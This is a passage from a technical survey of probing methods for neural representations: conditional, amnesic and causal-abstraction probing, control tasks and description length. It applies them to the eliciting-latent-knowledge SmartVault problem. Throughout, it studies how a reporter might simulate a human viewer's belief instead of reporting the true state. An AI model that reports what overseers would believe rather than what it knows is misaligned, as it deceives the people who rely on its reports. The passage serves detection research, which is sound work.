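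V-information doesn't account for how many labels the reader learns from, because it assumes the reader has already found the best function in the family. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, replace this ideal reader with an agent that starts from a prior and learns from N examples. Their Bayesian mutual information is the amount by which the representation reduces the agent's cross-entropy. In their probing set-up it starts at zero, because the agent's prior contains nothing about how to use the representation. With more examples, it approaches the V-information of the agent's family, or ordinary mutual information if the family includes the true probabilities. It can be negative along the way, as it was when agents with BERT's representations had very little data, overfitted, and predicted worse than a simple estimate of how common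 each label was. Similarly, a reporter trained on too few checkable questions could fail to learn how to read the diamond's location from the state, even if the location is readable.

### What the state adds to the footage

The owner wants usable information about D, but nobody has reliable labels for D on questions people can't check. Training uses the labels people gave. A developer might therefore measure whether adding the predictor's state to the footage improves predictions of those labels, and hope that an improvement means the reporter is using information the predictor computed.

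Conditional probing measures this kind of gain. The older practice was to take a probe's performance on a representation R and subtract its performance on a baseline B, such as word vectors without context. Hewitt and colleagues point out a flaw. Suppose a representation encodes only what a word's identity leaves open about its part of speech. Few words are ambiguous, so the probe does worse than the baseline, and the subtraction hides what the representation contributes. Their method gives the baseline to both probes:

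gain = Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

[B; R] is the two vectors joined end to end, and the 0 fills the place of the missing representation. With negative cross-entropy as the measure of performance, the gain estimates

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

For coarse parts of speech, simple subtraction gives 0.20 bits of information in ELMo's first contextual layer and 0.16 in its second, an apparent loss of a fifth. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word vectors also supply. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT with twelve contextual layers, the part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors similarly persisted into deep layers. Conditioning did not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

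For a reporter, the baseline is O, the representation is Z and the property is the label L. Suppose the labeller's answer depends only on what they saw, so that L = g(O) for some fixed function g. Then O alone settles L, which leaves no uncertainty for Z to remove:

I(L; Z | O) = H(L | O) − H(L | O, Z) = 0 − 0 = 0

This holds whatever is in Z. Even if the predictor had a hundred hidden cameras and a perfect model of the vault, its state would add nothing, because the labels don't reflect any of that information. If people make random labelling errors unrelated to the predictor's state, H(L | O) is above zero, but Z removes none of that uncertainty.

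With a restricted family, the gain can be positive. For example, suppose the footage has only two pixels, each bright or dark, and the viewer reports a diamond when they differ, because a difference means an edge. These pixels behave like h₁ and h₂, so a linear probe gets no information from them alone. If the predictor's state contains a variable that marks edges, adding the state gives the probe 1 bit. But the state might also contain a variable for the diamond's actual location. The two variables agree on checkable episodes, so either would produce the same gain. They disagree when a convincing fake is on the pedestal, and the edge variable then gives the viewer's answer. The human simulator also relies on an interpretation of the pixels, so it too benefits if the predictor has already computed one.

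Using the viewer's own answer, W, as the baseline removes this ambiguity. If the labels are the viewer's answers, a probe that can copy W already predicts them perfectly, so the gain is zero even for a linear family. A positive gain over W requires labels from someone who knows more. Christiano and colleagues describe such a person, an operator who runs the vault and tries to fool the viewers. In their example, a human could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, and a viewer who happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong.

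Suppose the viewer always answers "safe", while the operator records tampering in a quarter of the episodes. The operator's labels have an entropy of 0.81 bits, and knowing the viewer's answer W does not reduce it. If a limited reporter can read the tampering from the predictor's state, the gain is the full 0.81 bits.

| Source of labels | Baseline | Gain in mutual information | Gain in usable information |
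|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer | Footage and actions | Zero | Can be positive |
| Viewer | Viewer's answer | Zero | Zero |
| Operator | Footage and actions | Zero if the predictor has no other input | Can be positive |
| Operator | Viewer's answer | Can be positive | Can be positive |

A simulator of the ordinary viewer gains nothing over W. A simulator of the more thorough viewer, who checks all hundred weaknesses, gains the same 0.81 bits as the direct translator if the family has enough capacity to include it. Christiano and colleagues argue that this second simulator would give wrong answers in training only where the predictor had missed the operator's trick, and that the direct translator would be wrong there too. A gain over W shows that a reporter exceeds the ordinary viewer's limits, but it may not exceed the operator's.

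### Removing a property to see what breaks

A feature can be easy to read from a model's activations and still play no part in its predictions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether BERT uses a property by erasing it from the activations. They train a linear classifier to predict the property, then project the activations onto the directions the classifier does not use, so that the classifier can no longer distinguish the property's values. They repeat this on what remains, training a new classifier each time, until a new classifier does barely better than guessing the most common value. BERT then predicts words from the altered activations, and its accuracy should fall if it was using the property.

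Removing directions does some harm regardless of what they encode, so one control removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. Another control restores the correct values of the property and retrains the final step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
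|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

In this version of the test, BERT's input included the words it had to predict, and with its activations intact it got 94% of them right. Probes found phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet erasing the boundary information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by erasure (a rank correlation of about 0.09). Six points are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase boundary result shows that a good probe score doesn't guarantee that the model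 uses the information. The result for grammatical relations is the hardest to interpret, because removing 738 random directions, nearly all that BERT has, did almost as much damage as erasing the relations.

The finding on phrase boundaries applies only to BERT's final layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words and erased the boundaries from middle layers instead, accuracy fell, so the model may use the boundaries there and no longer need them by the final layer. The method also removes only what a linear classifier can find. When the words were visible and coarse parts of speech were erased from any of the first seven layers, they became readable again in later layers, to within 6 to 13 points of the usual accuracy. If a predictor kept a second, non-linear record of the diamond's location, erasing the linear one might have little effect on its predictions, and a researcher could wrongly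 conclude that the predictor didn't use the location.

### The criteria for knowledge

Amnesic probing measures use on average over a dataset. Christiano and colleagues' informal criteria for knowledge also concern the single case. They imagine a model that gives answer A to a question when a very different answer, A′, is better, and list features that would together strongly suggest it knew. The question is plainly about something in the world, people roughly understand that thing's observable effects, and the AI understands how people talk about it. The remaining criteria are causal:

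- The fact matters to the loss, in that the best output would have been different if the fact had been different.
- Some feature of the computation tracks the fact and lowers the loss by doing so.
- On this particular input, the output does much better in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would in a counterfactual world where A was the better answer, and it does so because of that same feature.

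Suppose that an hour after the theft, the fake screen falls over and reveals an empty pedestal, as the predictor forecast. The forecast scores well because the thief took the diamond, and it would have scored badly if the diamond had still been there. If a feature that tracks the diamond produced the forecast, then the predictor knew the diamond was gone, whatever its reporter answered. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that the criteria are necessary for knowledge, or that they could test an arbitrary network against them.

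### Causal maps of unlimited capacity

Causal abstraction is a more ambitious causal test that compares a network's computation with an algorithm people understand. The researcher chooses a reversible map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assigns some of those coordinates to each variable in the algorithm. To test the assignment, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one variable's coordinates from the second run into the first, converts the result back into activations and lets the first run finish. The researcher then swaps the same variable's value in the algorithm. If the network's and algorithm's outputs match for nearly all swaps, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm.

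Most researchers use a linear φ, but the definition doesn't require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this limit the test is uninformative, because any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps distinct inputs distinct and can lead to every output, and that the network is big enough to line up with the algorithm's sequence of steps.

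Pimentel and colleagues' theorem also relied on keeping inputs distinct, and the assumption plays a similar role here. An unlimited φ can compute any variable in the algorithm from a layer that preserves the whole input. It can also use the rest of the network to find activations that produce any output the algorithm specifies.

In experiments, a modest φ was enough to match a language model to an algorithm. The task was to complete sentences about two people. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right answer is Juana. The algorithm's one inner variable recorded the order of the names. With an eight-layer non-linear φ, a model of 410 million parameters matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, including the start, when its weights were random. The model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. A linear φ approached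 a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

These maps gave a poor match on the test sentences when the training sentences used a different set of names, so testing on new cases can expose some spurious maps. The linear map also followed the model's real ability more closely. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument for linear maps. They conclude that a researcher who allows non-linear maps has no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

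A reporter has the same freedom as φ. Its owner wants to show that the predictor has a variable for the diamond's location and that the variable behaves as people expect. Under the theorem's assumptions, a large enough map can always construct such a variable, whether or not the predictor computed one in any ordinary sense. Using interventions instead of correlations therefore doesn't remove the need to limit capacity.

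### When the predictor also models belief

Even if the map is simple and the test is sound, the predictor may use two variables, D for the diamond's location and M for what a guard in the vault believes about it. It needs M because a guard who thinks the diamond is gone will raise the alarm, and the camera will show the commotion. Erasing M would make the forecasts worse, and changing M would change them in sensible ways. A reporter that answers questions about the diamond by reading M is a human simulator, even though the predictor uses M.

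Tests of use are no better at detecting a simulator that contains its own model of a person. Such a simulator reads the predictor's record of the footage, which the predictor almost certainly needs to forecast footage. The error arises when the simulator turns that record into an answer, and erasing the record from the predictor doesn't test that step.

A more discriminating test is to check which forecasts change. Suppose the fake screen hides a theft, the guard suspects nothing, and the screen will soon fall over. The researcher alters one variable in the predictor's state and compares the new forecast with the old one.

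| Change to the state | Pedestal when the screen falls | Guard before the screen falls |
|---|---|---|
| None | Empty | Stays calm |
| D from "stolen" to "on pedestal" | Diamond visible | Stays calm |
| M from "safe" to "stolen" | Empty | Raises the alarm |

People know enough about diamonds and guards to say what each row should contain, as Christiano and colleagues' criteria require. The comparison uses two forecasts that anyone can watch, so it doesn't need a label for the diamond's real location. It can therefore be used on episodes that would fool a labeller, as long as the hidden fact shows up somewhere in the predicted footage.

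The effects of changing M and changing D are harder to tell apart in longer forecasts. An alarm brings the police, who may recover the diamond, so a change to M eventually affects the pedestal too. A change to D affects the guard as soon as the guard looks. The researcher therefore has to compare effects that occur before anyone reacts, and some settings have few of these. A language model's output is text, and people write what they believe, so whether a statement is true affects the text largely through someone's belief in it. Experiments that intervene on "truth directions" in language models face this problem.

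The variable most easily mistaken for D would represent the belief of someone who watches all the footage, because it agrees with D on every checkable episode. If no such person affects what the predictor has to forecast, computing this variable would do little to improve the forecasts. It would be useful if the owner reviews the recordings and acts on them, but even then it should influence the forecasts only through what the owner does next, so a test based on immediate physical effects would reject it.

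That test still depends on finding D. A linear map could miss it if the predictor stores the location in a non-linear form. Enlarging the map makes D easier to find, but also makes it easier to construct a variable within the map that could be mistaken for D.

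## Control tasks: measuring what a probe can memorise

To decide how large a probe or map should be, a researcher needs to know how much it could construct by itself. Hewitt and Liang measure this with what they call a control task, in which they train a second probe of the same kind on labels that have nothing to do with grammar.

### A random tag for every word

For part-of-speech tagging, they build the control task in three steps:

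1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, with each tag as likely as it is common in the treebank.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.

"Run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run". If the control task randomly assigns it the preposition tag, it counts as a preposition in both. The control task keeps the same inputs, the same 45 possible tags and roughly the same frequency for each tag, but knowing grammar no longer helps. A probe can learn the task only by identifying each word from its activations and memorising that word's tag. It has to guess the tags of words that weren't in the training data, so the best possible accuracy is roughly the share of test words that were. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

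The measurement only works if each word has a fixed tag. If every example had its own random label, a probe could memorise the training set and still do no better than chance on new examples. Some recent studies use this simpler version. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels in a three-way classification task and got an average accuracy of 0.332 across thirteen language models. A probe of any size should score about one third on such a test, so the test can expose a leak between training and test data but doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise.

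### Linear and multilayer probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo. The probes' hidden layers had 1,000 units by default. The most popular way to constrain probes at the time was dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training.

| Probe | Limit | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
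| Linear | None | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | None | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | Dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | None | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Two hidden layers | Dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Two hidden layers | 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

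Without limits, the probe with one hidden layer scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the control tags. The real-tag scores alone would give a researcher no reason to prefer either probe. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the multilayer probe's small advantage on the real tags may come from its greater capacity rather than from extracting more information from ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random tags, assigning the correct one to 71.2% of words.

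Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered real accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 12.2 points. The rank limit restricts the linear probe in a similar way, by forcing it to reduce the activations to ten weighted sums before scoring the tags. With 1,000 activations, 45 tags and no offsets, both limited probes have 10,450 weights, yet control accuracy is 64.0% for the linear probe and 80.6% for the probe with a hidden layer. The ReLU step adds capacity without adding weights, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise.

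Their second task was to find each word's grammatical parent, the word it depends on. In "black car", the parent of "black" is "car". The control randomly assigns each word one of three behaviours, so that it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, meaning it scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations with a matrix of learned weights.

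| Probe | Limit | Real parents (%) | Control parents (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | None | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear | Dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Bilinear | Weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer | None | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| One hidden layer | Dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| One hidden layer | Weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers | None | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
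| Two hidden layers | Dropout | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Two hidden layers | 50 units | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The probe with one hidden layer learned the random behaviours slightly better than it learned the grammar. But the multilayer probes found more of the real parents, even with limits chosen for selectivity, and the two-layer probe reached 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot capture some information about sentence structure, and that a researcher might reasonably accept lower selectivity to reach it.

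### Which limits helped

Four of the limits (a lower rank, a smaller hidden layer, weight decay and fewer training examples) could raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy, but each worked only over a narrow range of settings. Training on fewer sentences helped with parts of speech, because a probe needs fewer examples to learn them than to memorise random tags. Some of that gain is automatic, because a smaller training set contains fewer distinct words, which lowers the best possible control score. When the task was to predict each word's grammatical parent, training on fewer sentences badly reduced accuracy on the real task.

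Dropout made linear and bilinear probes more selective, but it did not reliably do so for multilayer probes. Early stopping had little effect on selectivity in part-of-speech tagging, but it improved the selectivity of multilayer probes at predicting each word's syntactic parent.

Christiano and colleagues group early stopping with weight decay as complexity penalties, but the two had different effects in Hewitt and Liang's experiments. A developer who stops training early to get a simpler reporter may get one that can memorise about as much as a reporter trained for longer. Neither result shows which method would favour a direct translator, since Hewitt and Liang were testing for memorised lists.

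### What control accuracy depends on

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as tasks that only the probe itself can learn. The probe's weights must store the random tags, but the probe also needs the representation to identify each word. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested how much the representation matters by replacing all the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with random ones. A linear probe's control accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, and a multilayer probe's from 69.6% to 45.7%. The probes and random tags were of the same kind as before, so the drop came from the representation.

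Their own method replaces the separate probe with a learned prefix, a series of artificial tokens placed before the text to make GPT-2 itself output the tag. On the random model, this method was barely better than always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns little by itself. By that test, it was the best of the three methods. But its selectivity on the trained model was 19.8, the lowest of the three, so it was the worst when judged by control tasks.

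Hewitt and Liang's own results also depend on the representation. The linear probe's control accuracy was 65.2% on ELMo's second layer, six points lower than on the first. Its accuracy on the real task was also slightly lower on the second layer (96.6% against 97.2%), and earlier researchers had taken such gaps to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang use the difference in control accuracy to offer another explanation, that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word and guess its usual tag.

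If a representation makes words very easy to identify, selectivity can be negative for a linear probe. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports this for the length of grammatical links and the depth of words in the sentence structure, at every stage of a model's training. Both properties depend more on context than on the word, so the probe predicted the random labels better. Selectivity still rose as the model learned, so it remained a useful measure of change.

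A control task also needs the same words in training and testing. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes models for the number of characters in a word, uses different words for training and testing, and argues that control tasks therefore do not apply. A probe cannot use memorised labels on new words, so it scores poorly on the control task whatever its capacity. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build a control task for a property of a whole sentence, because sentences seldom recur.

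Selectivity also depends on how long the control probe trains. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) got 96% accuracy on real tags and 63% on control tags with a multilayer probe on RoBERTa. The difference, a selectivity of 33, equals Hewitt and Liang's best linear result. But Starace and colleagues used 17 tags instead of 45, and trained the control probe for only as many updates as the real task had needed. Random tags may take longer to learn, so more training could have raised the 63%.

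### The relation to mutual information

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, use mutual information to defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had rejected, between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding the answer. With Y as the tag and H(Y | R) written as H(Y) − I(Y; R), the probe's cross-entropy becomes

loss = H(Y) − I(Y; R) + divergence

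A low loss can therefore come from a representation with much information about the tag or from a probe that has learned to predict it well. Let Y′ be the control tag and divergence′ the control probe's divergence. If Y′ has the same entropy as Y and is independent of R, subtracting the two losses gives

control loss − real loss = I(Y; R) + (divergence′ − divergence)

This equals the mutual information if the two probes fit their tasks equally well. Pimentel and colleagues had proposed a different control, which keeps the real tags and randomises the representation. Zhu and Rudzicz show that this control's error has almost the same form and conclude that the two controls are equivalent when the randomisation is done well.

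Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments support this claim less strongly than their paper suggests. Over more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16. They point out that the correlation between accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion is just as low (0.06 to 0.18), but this may only mean that all these rankings are noisy.

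The derivation also doesn't fit Hewitt and Liang's control exactly. Once the random draw is made, the word determines its control tag. If the representation identifies the word, it therefore has complete information about Y′, so I(Y′; R) equals H(Y′) instead of zero. The subtraction then gives

control loss − real loss = (divergence′ − divergence) − H(Y | R)

When the representation also determines the real tag, the last term is zero, leaving only how much better the probe fits the real tags than the random list. This compares usable information, so selectivity depends on the family of probes as well as the representation.

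### Why a human simulator passes

A similar control for the SmartVault could use the guards. Suppose 300 guards take turns on duty, and a developer assigns each guard a fixed random answer, yes or no. A reporter could learn these answers only by identifying the guard from the predictor's state and memorising each guard's answer. If the reporter did well, the developer would know that it had enough capacity to memorise the training episodes too.

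A human simulator doesn't need such a list, because it applies a general rule to the footage that works for guards and robbers that never appeared in training. The random control also gives the simulator and the direct translator the same selectivity. Both reporters give the same answers to checkable questions, so their accuracy on the real task is equal. The control accuracy comes from a separate reporter of the same form, trained on the random answers, so it doesn't depend on which of the two the original training found.

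Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This may be true when the reporter is a human simulator, because the predictor's state encodes what the footage shows. But the property would then be what a viewer would believe about the diamond's location, not the location itself.

Probes for belief do pass random controls. In one test in *CARD* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, a linear probe was 98.1% accurate at telling whether a character's belief in a scene was true or false, against 47.6% with shuffled labels. Language models also seem to work out beliefs by general methods. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines stories in which two characters change the state of two objects, sometimes without seeing each other. The model links each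 character, object and state, and retrieves the link when asked what the character believes. If one character can see the other, a further step updates the first one's beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) identifies components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These respond similarly to a person's false belief and to an outdated photograph. A reporter could reuse computations like these without memorising any cases.

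### Labelling with an observer's belief

A useful control must target the failure the researcher suspects. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, predict success or failure from states at different positions in a model's written reasoning, so a probe could score well just by learning which positions usually go with success. One control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between the states and the labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls, so they were using more than position.

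With reporters, the suspected failure is that they report an observer's belief. The corresponding control keeps the same inputs and labels them with what a less-informed observer believes. Christiano and colleagues' operator, who knows what really happened, can supply the other set of labels. The developer then does the following:

1. Collect episodes that include some in which the viewer is wrong, and record both the operator's answer and the viewer's.
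2. Train a fact reporter on the operator's answers.
3. Train a belief reporter of the same form on the viewer's answers, with the same inputs and the same training procedure.
4. Compare their accuracy on new episodes, each against its own kind of label, and the cost of reaching that accuracy. The cost could be the smallest hidden layer that suffices, the number of labels or a codelength.
5. Train an ordinary reporter only on episodes where the operator and the viewer agree, then test it where they disagree.

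The last step needs its own reporter because the two sets of labels are identical wherever the operator and viewer agree. The fact and belief reporters show how easily each rule can be learned from the predictor's state. The ordinary reporter shows which rule training produces when the labels fit both rules, as they do in ELK.

Suppose the developer has 5,000 episodes for training and 1,000 for testing. In the test set, the viewer is right in 800 episodes. In another 100, a fake screen hides a theft, and in the last 100, a fake screen shows an empty pedestal while the diamond is safe. Both kinds of deception are necessary, because otherwise a reporter that usually answered "safe" would look like a human simulator. The results, which are invented, might be:

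| Reporter | Training labels | Correct when the viewer is right (of 800) | Agrees with operator when the viewer is wrong (of 200) | Agrees with viewer when the viewer is wrong (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Operator's, on 5,000 episodes | 776 | 180 | 20 |
| Belief | Viewer's, on 5,000 episodes | 784 | 10 | 190 |
| Ordinary | Shared, on the 4,000 episodes where both agree | 780 | 30 | 170 |

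The fact reporter matches its own kind of label in 956 episodes out of 1,000 and the belief reporter in 974, so both rules can be learned from the state. If the fact reporter needed 40 hidden units to reach 95% accuracy and the belief reporter needed 10, a developer who cut the hidden layer to 10 units to increase selectivity would exclude the direct translator and keep the human simulator.

The ordinary reporter is right in 97.5% of the episodes where the viewer is right. If a reporter trained on the guards' random answers scores 55%, the ordinary reporter's selectivity is 42.5 percentage points, which is high. But in the 200 episodes where the viewer is wrong, the ordinary reporter gives the viewer's answer 170 times, so it is mostly simulating the viewer.

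### Fact and belief in stories

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) made part of this comparison with text in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. They gave Mistral-7B short stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, either with or without Noor seeing. If Noor doesn't see the swap, the statement "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" is true, but Noor would call it false. They labelled the same inputs once by fact and once by the character's belief, and trained the same kind of linear probe for both sets of labels on each attention head, a component that moves information between words.

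The best head for fact gave 97.8% accuracy and the best for belief gave 78.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most heads were no better than guessing for belief. Accuracy rose overall when the probes had a hidden layer, so some of the information was not available to a linear probe. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports work by Bortoletto and colleagues in which representations of the facts were fairly stable, but representations of other people's beliefs changed with details of the prompt that should not matter.

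In these stories, then, restricting probes to linear ones would favour fact over belief. The SmartVault may reverse that advantage, because its footage shows directly what a viewer will believe and the predictor has to infer the theft. The story instead states that the coworker swapped the milk, and the model has to infer what Noor missed. The type of input may also matter. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) used the same kind of probe on models that process video and text, and found many heads that accurately captured the character's belief.

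A probe that scores 97.8% on the stories could be reporting the facts or simulating a reader, because the "fact" label is also what any attentive reader would believe. Mallen and colleagues trained models to make errors whenever "Bob" appears in the prompt, which separates the truth from one character's answers, but people can still work out the truth.

### Questions beyond every available human

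An observer-belief control can detect only a reporter that simulates the observer who supplied the labels. Suppose a more thorough viewer sees through 150 of the 200 deceptions. A reporter that simulates this viewer perfectly would agree with the operator in those 150 cases and score as mostly truthful on the first control. The developer can build a second control from the thorough viewer's beliefs, but belief and fact would differ in only 50 episodes, and in none if the viewer understands everything the operator does.

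When no available person understands the tampering, the developer can still train a belief reporter on what people say they believe. But nobody can supply the labels for a fact reporter or identify the episodes in which people's belief is wrong. If the ordinary reporter's answer about such an episode differs from everyone's belief, the answer may reflect the predictor's latent knowledge or be a mistake, and the developer can't use the control to tell which.

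## Description length: counting the probe and its errors together

When reliable labels run out, a developer still has to choose among reporters that fit the available labels about equally well. One way to choose is by description length, which is the number of bits needed to describe a reporter plus the number needed to correct its mistakes. By this measure, a small reporter that makes a few mistakes can be better than a huge one that makes none.

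### Sending labels to someone who has the representation

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov imagine that Alice has a list of representations with their labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible labels and she ignores the representations, sending n labels takes n log₂ K bits. For 950,028 words of the Penn Treebank, each labeled with one of 45 tags, this is about 5.2 million bits.

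A probe lets Alice send less. If she and Bob share a probe that gives label y the probability p(y | x) for representation x, an efficient code can send all the labels in

data cost = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

A label takes 1 bit to encode if the probe gave it a probability of 50%, about 0.014 bits if the probe gave it 99%, and 6.6 bits if the probe gave it 1%. This is the same cross-entropy that ordinary training minimises.

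But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so she has to send that too. A two-part code sends the probe's parameters θ and then the labels:

L_two-part = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Sending every weight at a fixed precision is very wasteful. A probe with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about 2.07 million weights. At 16 bits each, they take 33 million bits, six times as many as it takes to send the labels without a probe.

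The variational code avoids most of this waste by sending each weight only as precisely as the predictions require. Alice and Bob first agree on a prior α, which is a probability distribution over the weights. Training then finds a second distribution, β, that expresses how much each weight could vary without harming the predictions:

L_variational = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

KL measures how far β departs from α, in bits, and E_β is the average over weights drawn from β. Suppose the prior for one weight is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A weight that has to be 1, give or take 0.01, takes 6.6 bits, and one that has to be 1, give or take 0.1, takes 3.3. A weight whose value doesn't matter can keep its prior distribution and takes no bits. Voita and Titov use a prior that also favours removing whole units during training.

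With an online code, Alice never sends the probe at all. She and Bob agree on its architecture, random seed and training procedure, and she sends the first block of labels without using a probe. Both then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses hers to encode the next block:

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

Here tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, θᵢ is the probe trained on those labels, and the sum runs over every block after the first. Suppose Alice sends 1,600 yes-or-no labels for each of two properties, and the probe learns one sooner than the other.

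| Labels sent | Labels the probe has learned from | Bits per label (learned sooner) | Total bits | Bits per label (learned later) | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.4 | 160 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.05 | 40 | 0.05 | 40 |
| All | | | 270 | | 530 |

By the last block the probes predict equally well, but one code is almost twice as long as the other. Voita and Titov subtract the bits needed to encode all the labels with the final probe from the online codelength, and treat the remainder as the description length of the probe. If encoding all 1,600 labels took 80 bits with each final probe, the probes' description lengths would be 190 and 450 bits.

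### Codelengths for ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo with a probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. The control task again gives each word a fixed random tag.

| Representation | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Variational code, real / control (kbits) | Online code, real / control (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
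| First contextual layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the first contextual layer, the two accuracies differ by less than six points, but the code for the random tags is more than five times as long. On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate for random tags than for real ones, but the random tags still have the longer code because the probe has to be more complex to predict them. For the first contextual layer, variational training cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to find suitable layer sizes by trial and error.

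The codelength comparison was stable across ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On the first contextual layer, the real tags took 82 to 85 kbits with the variational code and 87 to 96 with the online code. Codelengths for the random tags varied more (468 to 648 kbits variational, 477 to 790 online) but were always much longer. On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten settings. Changing the random seed could also change which contextual layer had the higher accuracy, while the codelengths still clearly distinguished the layers.

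Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version in which random matrices replaced all the weights above the word vectors. On part-of-speech tagging in a larger corpus, the first layer's accuracy was 97.8% in the trained model and 95.7% in the random one. The variational code was 209 kbits for the trained model and 273 for the random one, and the online code was 192 and 294. Codelength therefore separates the models more clearly than accuracy does. But the variational code for word vectors alone was 483 kbits, so the random model still saved 210 kbits, compared with 274 for the trained one.

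The two codes don't always agree. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for ELMo's second layer was slightly longer for the trained model than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kbits), but the online code was shorter (55 against 65 kbits).

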